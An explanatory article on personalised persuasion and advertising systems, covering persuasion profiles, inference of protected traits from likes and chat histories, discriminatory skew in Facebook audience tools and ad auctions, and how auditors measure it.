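# Discrimination and manipulation by persuasion systems that use personal data

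## How a personalised persuasion system works

A personalised persuasion system uses data about a person to choose the message, offer, price or timing most likely to change what that person does or believes. A social network can use one to pick an advert for each visitor, a shop to choose which customers to email a discount, and a political campaign to send dog owners a leaflet about dogs. Salespeople have long adjusted their pitch to the customer. Computers make it possible to record every attempt to persuade each of millions of people, and to use a statistical model based on those records to choose the next attempt.

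### One person's way through the cycle

Ruth, a fictional warehouse worker, wants to train as a bookkeeper and needs a loan to pay for the course. One night she searches for evening classes, reads two pages about fees, and types a question about borrowing with a poor credit record.

Each of those acts leaves data behind, including the search words, the pages, the hour and the rough location. Companies can add data on shopping, friendships, physical movements, health concerns, and even gait and keystrokes, according to Kohl in *The Pixelated Person*. What people do has also come to count for more than what they say they like. Kohl, Davey and Eisler (2019), in *Data-Driven Personalisation and the Law*, recount that once Netflix began streaming, its recommendations depended less on subscribers' star ratings and more on what they watched.

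The system uses these data to build a *profile*, the recorded and inferred facts and predictions it holds about one person. Much of Ruth's profile comes from data about other people. Content-based filtering predicts her behaviour from her own history, while collaborative filtering finds people whose behaviour resembles hers and assumes that she will respond as they did. Most systems mix the two. Kohl calls "personalisation" something of a misnomer because the system puts a person into a very small group, and it is tempting to fill the gaps in that person's record with the group's traits. If most people who searched as Ruth did were desperate for money, her profile may mark her as desperate too, even if she is not.

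The system then predicts how Ruth will respond. Suppose the college has three adverts for the same course. One quotes an expert, one gives the number of people who have enrolled, and one warns that places are running out. The system estimates the probability that Ruth will click or enrol after seeing each advert, and uses the estimates to choose one. On an advertising platform, the estimate feeds into an auction among advertisers. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the task as ranking thousands of adverts within milliseconds. A lender can choose a price as well as a message. Kohl describes a case almost identical to Ruth's, in which a company infers that someone is desperately searching for a loan and offers them a higher interest rate.

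Then the system records what Ruth does. If she enrols, she probably does so on the college's own website, so the platform needs the college to report the sale, as advertisers routinely do. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists several data companies whose software sends advertisers' sales records to OpenAI's advertising system.

Finally the model changes its estimates. Kaptein and van Halteren (2012), in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention*, set out a simple version of the arithmetic. Other people's responses suggest that an appeal succeeds with probability μ, and the system gives that expectation the weight of M observations. After it has tried the appeal on Ruth n times, with k successes, the new estimate is

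(k + Mμ) / (n + M).

Let M be 10. Quoting an expert works on 30% of people, but Ruth has ignored it all five times, so the estimate for her drops to 3/15, or 20%. Warning that places are running out works on 20% of people, but Ruth has responded three times out of five, so the estimate for her rises to 5/15, or 33%. The warning is now the better advert for Ruth, even though it works less well on the public in general.

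Five attempts are little evidence, though, and a system that always sent the appeal with the highest estimate might settle on the wrong one. Kaptein and van Halteren instead have the system draw a random value from each appeal's probability distribution and send the appeal with the highest draw. This way, the system occasionally retries appeals whose estimates are uncertain. Some of the messages Ruth receives are in effect small experiments on her, and the system adds the results to her profile.

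### Who runs these systems, and what they optimise

Someone must choose which measure a persuasion system should raise. On advertising platforms it is usually clicks or *conversions*, the purchases, sign-ups or other actions that an advertiser is paying for. Meta (2025) introduced its Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM) as a way to improve the performance of adverts and advertisers' return on their spending. Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026) describes the model as the foundation of advert recommendations across Instagram and Facebook. Meta (2026) also reports 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click-through rate among targeted users for a related ranking model that went live on Instagram in late 2025. When the advertiser is a lender, a conversion may be a signed loan, which counts the same whether or not the borrower can repay it.

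On a platform that personalises adverts, the advertiser chooses who may see an advert (*targeting*), and the platform chooses which of those people do (*ad delivery*). A college might target every adult in a city and still reach only the kind of people the platform's model predicts will click.

Shops use personalised persuasion to increase sales. Streaming services and social networks also use it to increase the time people spend on them, since advert-funded sites can show more adverts during a longer visit. When Netflix released *House of Cards* in 2013, it made ten trailers and matched them to subscribers' viewing habits, so fans of Kevin Spacey and fans of the director David Fincher saw different ones.

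Political campaigns want votes, but the ballot is secret, so their systems have to use substitutes such as clicks, donations and sign-ups. Before the 2016 Brexit referendum, the official Vote Leave campaign spent £2.7 million on Facebook adverts and commissioned 1,433 versions of them. According to Kohl and colleagues, the campaign aimed a message about Spanish bullfights at animal lovers and one about a European threat to the "cuppa" at tea enthusiasts. This practice of sending different messages to small groups or individuals according to their profiles is called *microtargeting*.

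AI assistants joined the list recently. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 2026, reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers about eight months after the launch. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that the system turns the context of a conversation into search queries, looks for matching adverts, and has a language model nominate candidates, while a separate system writes the reply. Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that advertisers cannot see the queries that their adverts match. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced tests in which a person who clicks an advert starts a conversation with the business's own AI agent. Ruth could then ask the lender's agent about the loan, and the agent could answer her doubts one by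 one.

### From persuasive computers to persuasion profiles

The study of computers as persuaders took shape in the late 1990s around B. J. Fogg, a researcher at Stanford University. In *Persuasive Computers*, Fogg (1998) defined persuasion as an attempt to shape, reinforce or change what people do, feel or think. The definition requires intent, so a rainstorm that causes people to buy umbrellas does not persuade them. Since machines have no intentions, Fogg attributed the intent to the people who design a technology, give it to someone else or adopt it to change their own habits. Fogg's book *Persuasive Technology* applies the term to any interactive computing system designed to change attitudes or behaviour.

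Most of Fogg's early examples had an obvious purpose. One was a heart-rate monitor that sounded an alarm when the wearer's pulse left a chosen range. He already had misgivings about others, including a slot machine that used animation to make gambling more compelling, and software that seemed to require registration and then dialled the company to transfer personal information. His test of intent is harder to apply to a system that adapts by itself. The college intends to fill its places and the platform's engineers intend to raise conversions, but nobody decides that Ruth in particular should get the warning about scarce places.

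Fogg used the phrase "persuasion profiling" in lectures from 2004, and Kaptein and Eckles (2010) developed the idea into a definite proposal in *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*. A bookshop adapts the *end* when it recommends different books to different people. It adapts the *means* when it offers everyone the same book but tells one customer that experts recommend it and another that it is almost out of stock. A persuasion profile records the expected effect of each kind of appeal on one person. Profiles often draw on the six kinds described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini: returning a favour, scarcity, authority, consistency with past commitments, following the crowd, and liking the person who asks.

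Kaptein and Eckles saw two reasons for concern. The first is that a persuasion profile built in one setting may be usable in another. In their scenario, a bookshop finds that a customer is easily swayed by authority and sells this finding to a political party. The party then sends the customer a leaflet full of endorsements from retired politicians, while the neighbour's leaflet stresses that everyone in the area votes for the party. The second is that the technique works best when people don't know it is being used. A shop benefits from telling customers that a recommendation is personal, but a leaflet that said it quoted experts because the reader tends to obey them would probably put the reader on guard.

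Portability requires only that the difference between Ruth's response to experts and the average person's stay roughly the same from one setting to the next, even if experts are worse at winning votes than at selling books. In 2010 Kaptein and Eckles argued that this was reasonable to expect, but they had little direct evidence. *Heterogeneity in the Effects of Online Persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012) reported two later experiments that strengthened part of the case. Appeals that worked on average had a negative estimated effect on many individuals, and the pattern held over three weekly sessions. Personality measures explained little of the variation, which gives companies a reason to observe people's responses instead of giving them questionnaires. However, stability over a few weeks does not show that the differences carry over from books to votes.

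Kaptein and van Halteren tested the full cycle in 2011, in a commercial service that encouraged exercise. Users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Those who forgot got an email after three days and another after six. The researchers randomly assigned 1,129 users to one of four kinds of reminder, and counted a reminder as successful if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

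| Reminder | Success rate | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, with no added appeal | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Authority, the favourite in a pretest | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random mix of appeals | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Chosen by persuasion profile | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest raw success rate, but the differences between the four groups could have been due to chance. As users received more reminders, the success rate of the profile-based messages fell more slowly than that of the plain or authority messages. It did not fall significantly more slowly than that of the random mix, so variety may explain part of the benefit. The differences in dropout were not statistically significant either. The benefit was modest, but the system had only three kinds of appeal to choose from and no data on its users except their responses.

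### What people gain

Ruth may well benefit from some of this. An advert for a course she can afford, on evenings when she is free, is more useful to her than one for yacht insurance. Kohl grants that personalisation helps people deal with an otherwise unmanageable amount of information, spares businesses the cost of advertising to uninterested people, and gives the general public some of the tailored service that only an elite used to get.

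Advertising also pays for free services. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put the company's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and said that adverts help to keep a free version of ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, but a free assistant is useful to a person in Ruth's position.

In a health example, Kaptein and Eckles imagine John, who dislikes being told what to do and exercises less after an app sends him a doctor's recommendations. A designer can foresee that some users will react like John, so giving everyone the same message also has a drawback. Kaptein and Eckles judge the failure to adapt to be the ethical fault here, but they do not conclude that designers should therefore build persuasion profiles.

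Whether an inference helps or harms someone depends largely on who holds it. A charity that knew Ruth needed money urgently could reach her with debt advice, while a lender could use the same knowledge to charge her more.

### Three questions to keep apart

Whittlestone, Vold and Alexandrova, in *The potential harms of online targeting*, list discrimination and the undermining of autonomy as separate harms, while noting that such harms interact. Public argument tends to run them together, along with the assumption that personalised messages are unusually powerful. There are three questions here:

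- Does the system treat groups unequally?
- Does personalisation make its messages more persuasive?
- Is its influence wrongful?

Discrimination law in the United States divides unequal treatment into two kinds. *Disparate treatment* means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. For example, a landlord might have used Facebook's former option to hide housing adverts from people of a particular race. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. If the platform shows the bookkeeping advert to people who resemble those who clicked on it before, and those people were mostly men, Ruth may never see it, even though nobody took her sex into account. This is disparate impact if the practice lacks sufficient justification.

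Measuring how much persuasive power tailoring adds requires experiments with the right comparison. The *tailoring gain* is the extra persuasion from giving each person the message predicted to suit them, compared with giving everyone the best single message. Comparing a tailored email with no email doesn't measure this gain, because an untailored email might have worked just as well. In the exercise trial, the strongest alternative to tailoring was a plain reminder.

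Whether influence is wrongful depends largely on how it works. Persuasion, in the narrower sense used here, gives a person reasons they can weigh for themselves, as when the college tells Ruth how many of its graduates found work. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's decision-making, as when a lender shows her a false deadline at the moment she seems most anxious. Philosophers dispute the exact definition of manipulation. Coercion leaves a person no acceptable alternative, as when an employer threatens to dismiss her unless she signs.

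A persuasion system can be discriminatory, manipulative or highly persuasive, in any combination. A lender that shows the same false deadline to every visitor manipulates them without personalising anything. An honest job advert that reaches mostly men is unequal but not manipulative. A well-matched message about giving up smoking could be highly persuasive without wronging anyone. A lender would raise all three concerns if its model detected urgent need, timed a false deadline to it and so won more signatures, mostly from one ethnic group. An audit of who saw the offer would test for discrimination, an experiment against the best standard message would test whether personalisation made the offer more persuasive, and an account of how the deadline affected the people who signed would help establish whether it manipulated them.

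## How profiles reveal protected traits and weaknesses

Ruth has not told the college or the lender her race, age or income. Her profile may still contain reasonably accurate guesses at all three, because groups differ in what they read, buy, watch and like. A company that knows the habits of many people who did state their traits can use that data to infer Ruth's traits from her habits.

### The arithmetic of a guess

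Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, A and B. On a social network, 60% of group A likes a certain page, against 10% of group B. Ruth likes the page. Bayes' rule gives the probability that she belongs to group A:

P(A | like) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 86%.

The calculation is easier to extend using odds. The like is six times as common in A as in B, so it turns even odds into odds of 6 to 1. A second signal of the same strength, independent of the first within each group, multiplies the odds by six again, giving 36 to 1, or a probability of 97%.

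Weak signals can also become strong evidence when combined. If 30% of group A and 20% of group B like a page, a like multiplies the odds that someone belongs to A by only 1.5, but ten such independent signals raise even odds to about 58 to 1, or a 98% probability. Real signals overlap (someone who likes a singer probably also likes the singer's latest album), so ten of them provide less evidence than this, but a large platform has thousands.

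The accuracy of a guess also depends on the size of the group. If A makes up only 5% of the population, one strong like raises the probability that a person belongs to A from 5% to 24%, and two raise it to 65%. Guesses that someone belongs to a small minority are therefore wrong more often than the strength of the signals suggests.

Deleting the race or sex field from a database leaves all these signals in place. Each one is a *proxy*, a permitted piece of data that reveals a protected trait. For example, a lender whose past borrowers mostly belonged to group A might train a model to find similar people without including anyone's group in the data. People who like the page tend to resemble past borrowers, so the model scores them higher, and 86% of them belong to A. The model never has to calculate anyone's race. The lender could delete the page as well, but the ten weak signals together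 would reveal group membership almost as well, and a lender that deleted every signal correlated with race would have little left to predict with.

### Likes, posts and private weaknesses

In the best-known demonstration, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) predicted personal traits from the Facebook likes of 58,466 American volunteers, who averaged about 170 likes each. The study condensed nearly 56,000 different likes into 100 underlying patterns and used regression to predict each trait from them. The model distinguished Black from white users 95% of the time, men from women 93%, gay from straight men 88%, and Democrats from Republicans 85%. Fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied mostly on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, that were each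 weak evidence on their own.

These percentages give the chance that the model correctly ranks a pair of users, one from each group, so guessing would score 50%. Because only 4.3% of the men in the sample counted as gay, a list of the men the model rated most likely to be gay could still contain many straight men.

The same likes could also be used to predict signs of vulnerability. The model predicted smoking, drinking and drug use with 65% to 73% accuracy, and whether a user's parents had separated with 60% accuracy, slightly better than chance. Its predictions of emotional stability were weaker, but Kosinski and colleagues suggested that insurers could use them to emphasise security in adverts to anxious people and potential threats in adverts to calm ones. The accuracy of these predictions does not establish whether such matching makes adverts more persuasive.

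Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) later predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Facebook likes and posts in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*. The correlation was up to 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in income. *Mining Digital Traces of Facebook Activity for the Prediction of Individual Differences* found that Facebook activity moderately predicted a tendency towards compulsive use of social networks. The study presents this as a way to find users at risk, but a company that earns money from long visits could use the same score to find its most profitable users.

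All these models needed training data from people whose traits the researchers already knew. Large language models removed that requirement. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine models the comments from 520 Reddit profiles and asked them to infer eight attributes of each writer, including location, income and relationship status. The first guess was right up to 85% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. One commenter had complained of getting stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. Commercial software that strips personal details from text missed many such clues.

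The 85%, however, measures agreement with careful human readers, on traits those readers could find. The researchers produced the correct answers themselves by reading the profiles, sometimes with the help of a search engine.

### What newer measurements show

Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, avoided this problem by asking people directly. They obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and each user's age bracket, gender and country. They removed messages in which users described their own demographics, then used Llama 3.3, an openly available model, to infer the three traits from the remaining messages. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and combine how often the model's labels were right with how many members of each group it found.

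| Trait | Always guessing the commonest answer | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The first 5% of a person's history was typically enough for Llama 3.3 to infer their country or gender correctly, and its answer did not change afterwards. Llama 3.3 is far from the strongest model available, and Zaman and Garimella note that leading commercial models might infer more.

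A subgroup of 212 Indian users also donated their Google and YouTube histories. ChatGPT conversations were the best source for inferring age, education and voting preference, Google searches for gender and income, and YouTube searches for religion. Income and voting preference remained hard to infer from any of the three sources. But users often volunteer sensitive facts, so a system doesn't need to infer them. About a third of the 1.24 million messages in the full collection contained personal information. Of those, 12% concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood, and 6% concerned money, as Ruth's question about borrowing with a poor credit record would have.

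The adverts a person receives can reveal their private traits. Meta removed the options for targeting people by political belief, religion, sexual orientation and health causes in 2022, but its system still chooses who sees each advert, and its choices correlate with private traits. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to infer the traits of 891 Australians from 435,000 adverts that Facebook had shown them. The model identified gender correctly 75% of the time and preferred political party 40% of the time, compared with 20% for party guesses drawn from the national distribution. It did no better than chance at identifying the exact income bracket. Any browser extension with permission to read web pages could collect the same adverts, so an outsider can exploit Meta's profiling without access to its data.

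Chen and colleagues also compared newer models with six people on 100 browsing sessions. GPT-5 identified gender in 76% of sessions and the people in 74%, a gap too small to be meaningful in a sample of that size. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a clearer lead on education, which it identified in 51% of sessions, compared with 34% for the people. The people saw only the images, while the models received prepared descriptions of each advert, so the descriptions may explain part of that lead.

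### Audiences that resemble a customer list

An advertiser doesn't have to name a trait, or even know about it, to select people by it. Facebook's *Lookalike Audiences* tool, introduced for finding new customers, works as follows:

1. The advertiser uploads a list of existing customers, with details such as names, email addresses and phone numbers.
2. Facebook matches the list to its users. The matched users form the *source audience*.
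3. The advertiser picks a country and a size, between 1% and 10% of the country's users.
4. Facebook looks for qualities that the source audience has in common, and selects the users who are most similar.
5. The advertiser targets those users, and the platform decides which of them actually see the advert.

If the customers are mostly men, the qualities they have in common will include many that are typical of men.

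A series of lawsuits challenged this tool and several others. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica had shown that advertisers could hide housing adverts from people in Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories. When they tried again a year later, Facebook approved every discriminatory advert within three minutes, as Zang recounts in *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, sued in March 2018 after its own investigation found that advertisers could exclude "moms of preschool kids" and people interested in "English as a second language", both obvious proxies for protected traits.

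Facebook settled this case and four others in March 2019. The ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) lists the changes to adverts for housing, jobs and credit. Advertisers had to use a separate portal, where they could no longer target by age, gender, postcode or "multicultural affinity", or by any option that appeared to relate to a protected trait. Any area they targeted had to extend at least 15 miles from a chosen point, which made it harder to pick out single neighbourhoods. Facebook also agreed to let users search all current housing adverts, including those it had not shown them.

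For these adverts Facebook replaced Lookalike Audiences with *Special Ad Audiences*. The new tool did the same job but did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, postcode or the "interested in" field, which indicates sexual orientation. The change allowed an unusual test of whether removing demographic inputs from a large commercial system removes the bias from its results.

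For *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* (2019), Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues drew lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, varied the proportion of men, and fed each list to the Lookalike and Special Ad audience tools. They then showed each resulting audience the same bland advert for a search engine. When the list contained only women, the Lookalike audience was 96.1% women and the Special Ad audience 91.2%. They found the same pattern for age.

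They also simulated an employer looking for people like its current staff, using Facebook as the employer. They aimed a job advert at a Special Ad audience built from Facebook employees. Of the people it reached, 88% were men, and nearly half were men aged 25 to 34. When the audience was built from random Americans, 54% were men.

Facebook does not report the race of the people an advert reaches, so Zang measured racial bias indirectly. Advertisers can see an audience's estimated size and can exclude one audience from another. In January 2021, Zang uploaded a list of a million Black voters from North Carolina. Excluding a Lookalike audience built from other Black voters cut the estimated reach by 139,000. The same exclusion cut the estimated reach of a million white voters by 17,000. Black voters therefore made up 89% of the overlap, whereas an unbiased tool would have produced about 50%.

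| Source list | Group counted | Unbiased result | Lookalike, 2020 / 2021 | Special Ad, 2020 / 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Black | 50% | 83% / 89% | 83% / 76% |
| White voters | White | 50% | 73% / 71% | 83% / 81% |
| Asian voters | Asian | 33% | 51% / 68% | 44% / 36% |

The figures cover only people on the North Carolina lists, who are a small part of each audience, so they suggest the make-up of the whole audience but don't establish it. Sapiezynski and colleagues, who devised the method, got racial results in the same direction and give the same warning about them.

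Removing the demographic inputs did little to reduce the skew for Black and white source lists, and the Special Ad audiences built from white voters were more skewed than the Lookalike ones. For Asian voters in 2021, however, the Special Ad tool came close to the unbiased figure while the Lookalike tool did not. Nobody outside Facebook can tell whether removing the inputs caused the difference.

The Special Ad tool ignored postcodes, but in Zang's 2021 test, a source list of Black voters from majority-Black postcodes produced an audience with a Black share 12 percentage points higher than the audience from a list of Black voters across the whole state. Other data evidently reflected where people lived. Americans of different races also tend to visit different websites and follow different accounts. On average, white people make up 91% of a white American's social network, and Black people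 83% of a Black American's. Using many overlapping clues like these, a model without the race field can select nearly the same people as a model that has it. The tool was built to find similar people, and Sapiezynski and colleagues stress that they do not think Facebook built it incorrectly or broke the settlement.

The finding also mattered for the law. In 2019 the US housing department proposed a rule that would have helped companies defend against disparate impact claims by showing that their models did not rely on protected traits or close substitutes. The department dropped that wording from the final rule in 2020 after public criticism. Meta gave up Special Ad Audiences under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department.

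### When the label is wrong

Profiles can also be badly wrong. In 2020, Facebook's "African American (US)" category included 43% of the Black voters and 39% of the white voters whom Zang could reach in North Carolina, so the label multiplied the odds that a voter was Black by only 1.1. Because the state has far more white voters than Black voters, the category contained about 428,000 white voters and 150,000 Black voters.

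In August 2020 Facebook withdrew its most criticised racial label but kept an interest category called "African-American Culture", which advertisers outside housing, jobs and credit could still use. In 2021 this category covered 37% of Black voters and 8% of white voters, so being in it multiplied the odds that a voter was Black rather than white by 4.6. It separated the two groups much better than the withdrawn label had.

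The profiles that data brokers compile and sell to advertisers are often inaccurate too. In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) checked more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers in three field tests. According to a summary in *Frontier Papers*, an automated campaign delivered 59% of its adverts to the intended group. In another test, the brokers' profiles identified the right people 24.4% of the time, compared with 26.5% for random selection. Neumann later told The Record that many brokers' profiles in 2024 were no better than those he had measured eight years earlier.

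Language models' errors follow stereotypes, whereas brokers' errors may be close to random. In the ChatGPT study, Llama 3.3 correctly identified 89% of the men but only 50% of the women. Zaman and Garimella read the model's explanations and found that it treated questions about programming or finance as evidence that a user was male, and technical skill or fluent English as evidence that a user was American or British. It correctly labelled only 53% of the Pakistani users. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over, because it treated interests such as 3D modelling software as signs of youth.

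Stereotypes of this kind can raise a model's average accuracy, which makes them hard to detect in ordinary data. For example, older people often write more formally, so a model that equates formality with age will usually seem accurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on three texts that broke the usual link between style and age, and reported confident but wrong attributions. Three texts are too few to estimate how often such mistakes occur.

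Errors that follow stereotypes harm equal treatment more than random errors do. A female programmer whose profile lists her as a man will see whatever the system shows male programmers, which may even benefit her. But if an advertiser is looking for women in technology, the system will overlook her because it took her being a programmer as a sign that she is a man.

### Discrimination by association

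Facebook defended its ethnic categories by saying that they recorded "affinity, not ethnicity". Users in the "African American" category had shown an interest in certain content, and the company made no claim about their race. If anti-discrimination law protects people only for traits they actually have, this defence has some force, and the 428,000 white voters in the category would have no grounds for complaint.

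Wachter (2019), in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, argues that European law can address affinity profiling through the concept of *discrimination by association*. On this view, a person can have a claim if they were treated significantly worse because of a real or assumed link to a protected group, even if they don't belong to it. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising* gives the example of someone with many gay friends on Facebook. An advertiser might infer, rightly or wrongly, that this person is gay and exclude them from an offer. A straight person excluded this way could bring a claim, and so could a man whom a system had misclassified as a woman. A gay person could bring one without having to reveal their sexual orientation in court.

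The concept is most useful where labels are inaccurate. Suppose a landlord had excluded Facebook's "African American" category from a housing advert in 2020. This would have hidden the advert from 43% of Black voters and 39% of white voters, a gap too small to look like much of a disparate impact in a statistical comparison. Yet the landlord would have chosen the category for its name. Wachter's approach focuses on the reason for the exclusion, so the label's inaccuracy would not excuse it.

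The approach is hard to apply because people rarely learn which adverts they did not see, or which label was responsible. Wachter accepts that this secrecy could defeat many claims. The argument also requires a link to a group that the law already protects. If a model puts Ruth among people who search for loans late at night, and a lender charges that group more, she may be unable to link the higher price to a protected group.

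## How ad delivery gives groups unequal access to opportunities

Even if the college targets every adult in Ruth's city, its bookkeeping advert has to win an auction each time the platform has a slot to fill for one of them. Across these auctions, small differences in the platform's predictions about people can add up to a large *skew*, a difference between the demographic make-up of the people an advert reaches and that of a stated baseline, such as everyone the advertiser targeted.

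Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard University, published the first well-known evidence of unequal ad delivery in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013). She searched for more than 2,000 names on Google and on the Reuters website, which carried Google's adverts. On Reuters, names typical of Black Americans were 25% more likely than names typical of white Americans to bring up an advert suggesting the person had an arrest record. Sweeney could not tell whether the advertiser, Google or the people who clicked had caused the difference. Later researchers bought adverts themselves to separate these causes.

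### How the auction chooses an audience

Meta gives each slot to the advert with the highest *total value*:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to produce that result. The quality score is Meta's assessment of the advert, based partly on how often people hide it.

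Suppose the college bids $5 for a click and its advert has a quality score of 0.01. The platform predicts that men will click 2% of the time and women 1.6% of the time. For a man, the advert's total value is 5 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.11. For a woman, it is 5 × 0.016 + 0.01 = 0.09. If the best rival advert has a total value of 0.10 in every auction, every man sees the college's advert and no woman does, even though the predicted click rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points.

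Rivals vary from auction to auction, so the college would rarely win every auction for men and none for women. If the best rival's value were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15, the college would win 60% of the auctions for men and 40% of those for women. Men would then be 50% more likely than women to see the advert, although the platform predicted they were only 25% more likely to click on it.

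The college could bid more, but it would first have to notice the problem. At $6 a click, its advert would be worth 0.13 for a man and 0.106 for a woman, so it would beat a rival worth 0.10 in both cases.

The formula is also a simplification. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) notes that platforms avoid showing the same person one advertiser's ads too often, may spread a budget over several days, and don't publish the exact rules.

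### Why equal targeting produces unequal audiences

A platform has to predict an advert's click rate before anyone has seen it, and it does so partly from the advert's content. Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook adverts to find out how much content affects who sees an advert. With identical targeting, adverts about bodybuilding reached audiences over 80% male, and adverts about cosmetics reached audiences over 90% female. Adverts about hip-hop could reach an audience over 85% Black, and adverts about country music could reach one over 80% white. The picture had a particularly strong effect. An advert with a stereotypically male headline and text but a stereotypically female picture reached women at the same rate as one that was stereotypically female throughout.

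The researchers then made the pictures more than 98% transparent. Each advert looked like a blank white square to a person, but software could still read the image. Adverts with hidden "male" pictures still reached a significantly different audience from those with hidden "female" pictures. Viewers could not see the pictures, so their reactions to them cannot have caused the difference. Facebook had evidently classified the images automatically and predicted who would find them relevant.

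The people pictured in an advert also affect who sees it. *Measurement and analysis of implied identity in ad delivery optimization* (2022) found that Facebook showed adverts with pictures of Black people to more Black users, and adverts with pictures of older people to older users. An employer that uses a photo of its current staff in a job advert may therefore reach more people who look like those staff.

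A group can also miss an advert because other advertisers compete harder for its attention. Suppose the platform predicts a 2% click rate for both sexes, so the college's advert is worth 0.11 in every auction. If competition among fashion and cosmetics companies raises the value of the best rival advert to 0.12 for women, while the best rival for men stays at 0.10, the platform will show the college's advert to men but not to women.

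For *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran a Facebook advert for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in 191 countries, targeting men and women alike. It reached over 20% more men than women, and the gap was especially wide among people in their prime working years. Yet women who saw the advert were more likely than men to click on it, and the gap did not follow differences between countries in women's education or employment. Lambrecht and Tucker argue that adverts cost more to show to younger women because many advertisers want to reach them, so a system that looks for the cheapest clicks shows the advert to more men.

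Ali and colleagues got a similar result by changing only the budget. Their lowest-budget campaigns reached audiences that were over 55% men, and their highest-budget ones reached audiences that were under 45% men. An employer with little money can therefore reach fewer women without knowing it. US employers can no longer correct this imbalance on Facebook by running a separate campaign for women with a higher bid, because the 2019 settlement removed gender targeting from job adverts.

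Finally, groups may respond at different rates, and the system updates its predictions from their responses. Each click by a man raises the predicted click rate for men, so the advert wins more auctions to be shown to men and gets more clicks from them. The system collects little data about women. In the all-or-nothing example, women's true click rate could be 2.4% instead of the predicted 1.6%, and the platform would not find out because no woman saw the advert. Occasional retries reduce this problem only if they gather enough responses from each group.

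*Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2024) revisits Sweeney's finding. Lambrecht and Tucker placed their own adverts next to Google searches for names, and the adverts appeared more often with typically Black names even though people clicked at similar rates. Those names were less common, so Google took longer to learn that the advert was poor and kept showing it. An ad system can therefore treat groups differently when it has less data on one of them, even if people respond to the adverts in the same way.

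### How outsiders measure the skew

An employer's job advert may reach an audience that is 60% male for reasons unrelated to its content. More men than women may have been using Facebook that week, or a large retailer may have been outbidding other advertisers to reach women. Auditors therefore run *paired adverts*, two adverts that target the same audience at the same time with the same budget. A shortage of women online affects both adverts, so it cannot explain a difference between the audiences they reach.

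Measuring race takes an extra step, because Meta reports where an advert's viewers are but not what race they are. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, followed a method that Ali and colleagues had used earlier:

1. They took names and addresses from North Carolina's public voter records, which include each voter's race.
2. They selected white voters from some of the state's media markets, the areas that Meta uses in its location reports, and an equal number of Black voters from other markets.
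3. They uploaded all these voters as one audience and ran both adverts to it.
4. They counted how many times Meta had shown each advert in each market. The audience in any one market was either all white or all Black, so the location of an impression revealed the viewer's race.

Auditors can repeat the test with the markets swapped, to make sure that they are measuring race and not some local event.

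Suppose 56% of the people who see one advert are Black, compared with 50% for another. If each advert reaches only 200 people, chance alone would produce a gap this large almost a quarter of the time. If each reaches 1,000, it would do so less than 1% of the time. Auditors therefore have to pay to show adverts to many people in order to detect modest skews.

Most American states do not record race in their voter files, so auditors there may have to guess it from names and addresses. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2025), Imana, Korolova and Heidemann showed that errors in these guesses can hide skew in ad delivery. For example, if one advert's audience is 60% Black and another's is 50%, an auditor who mislabels a fifth of Black people and a fifth of everyone else will measure 56% and 50%, shrinking the gap from ten percentage points to six. The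 paper proposes a correction for the expected error, which makes the test for skew more sensitive.

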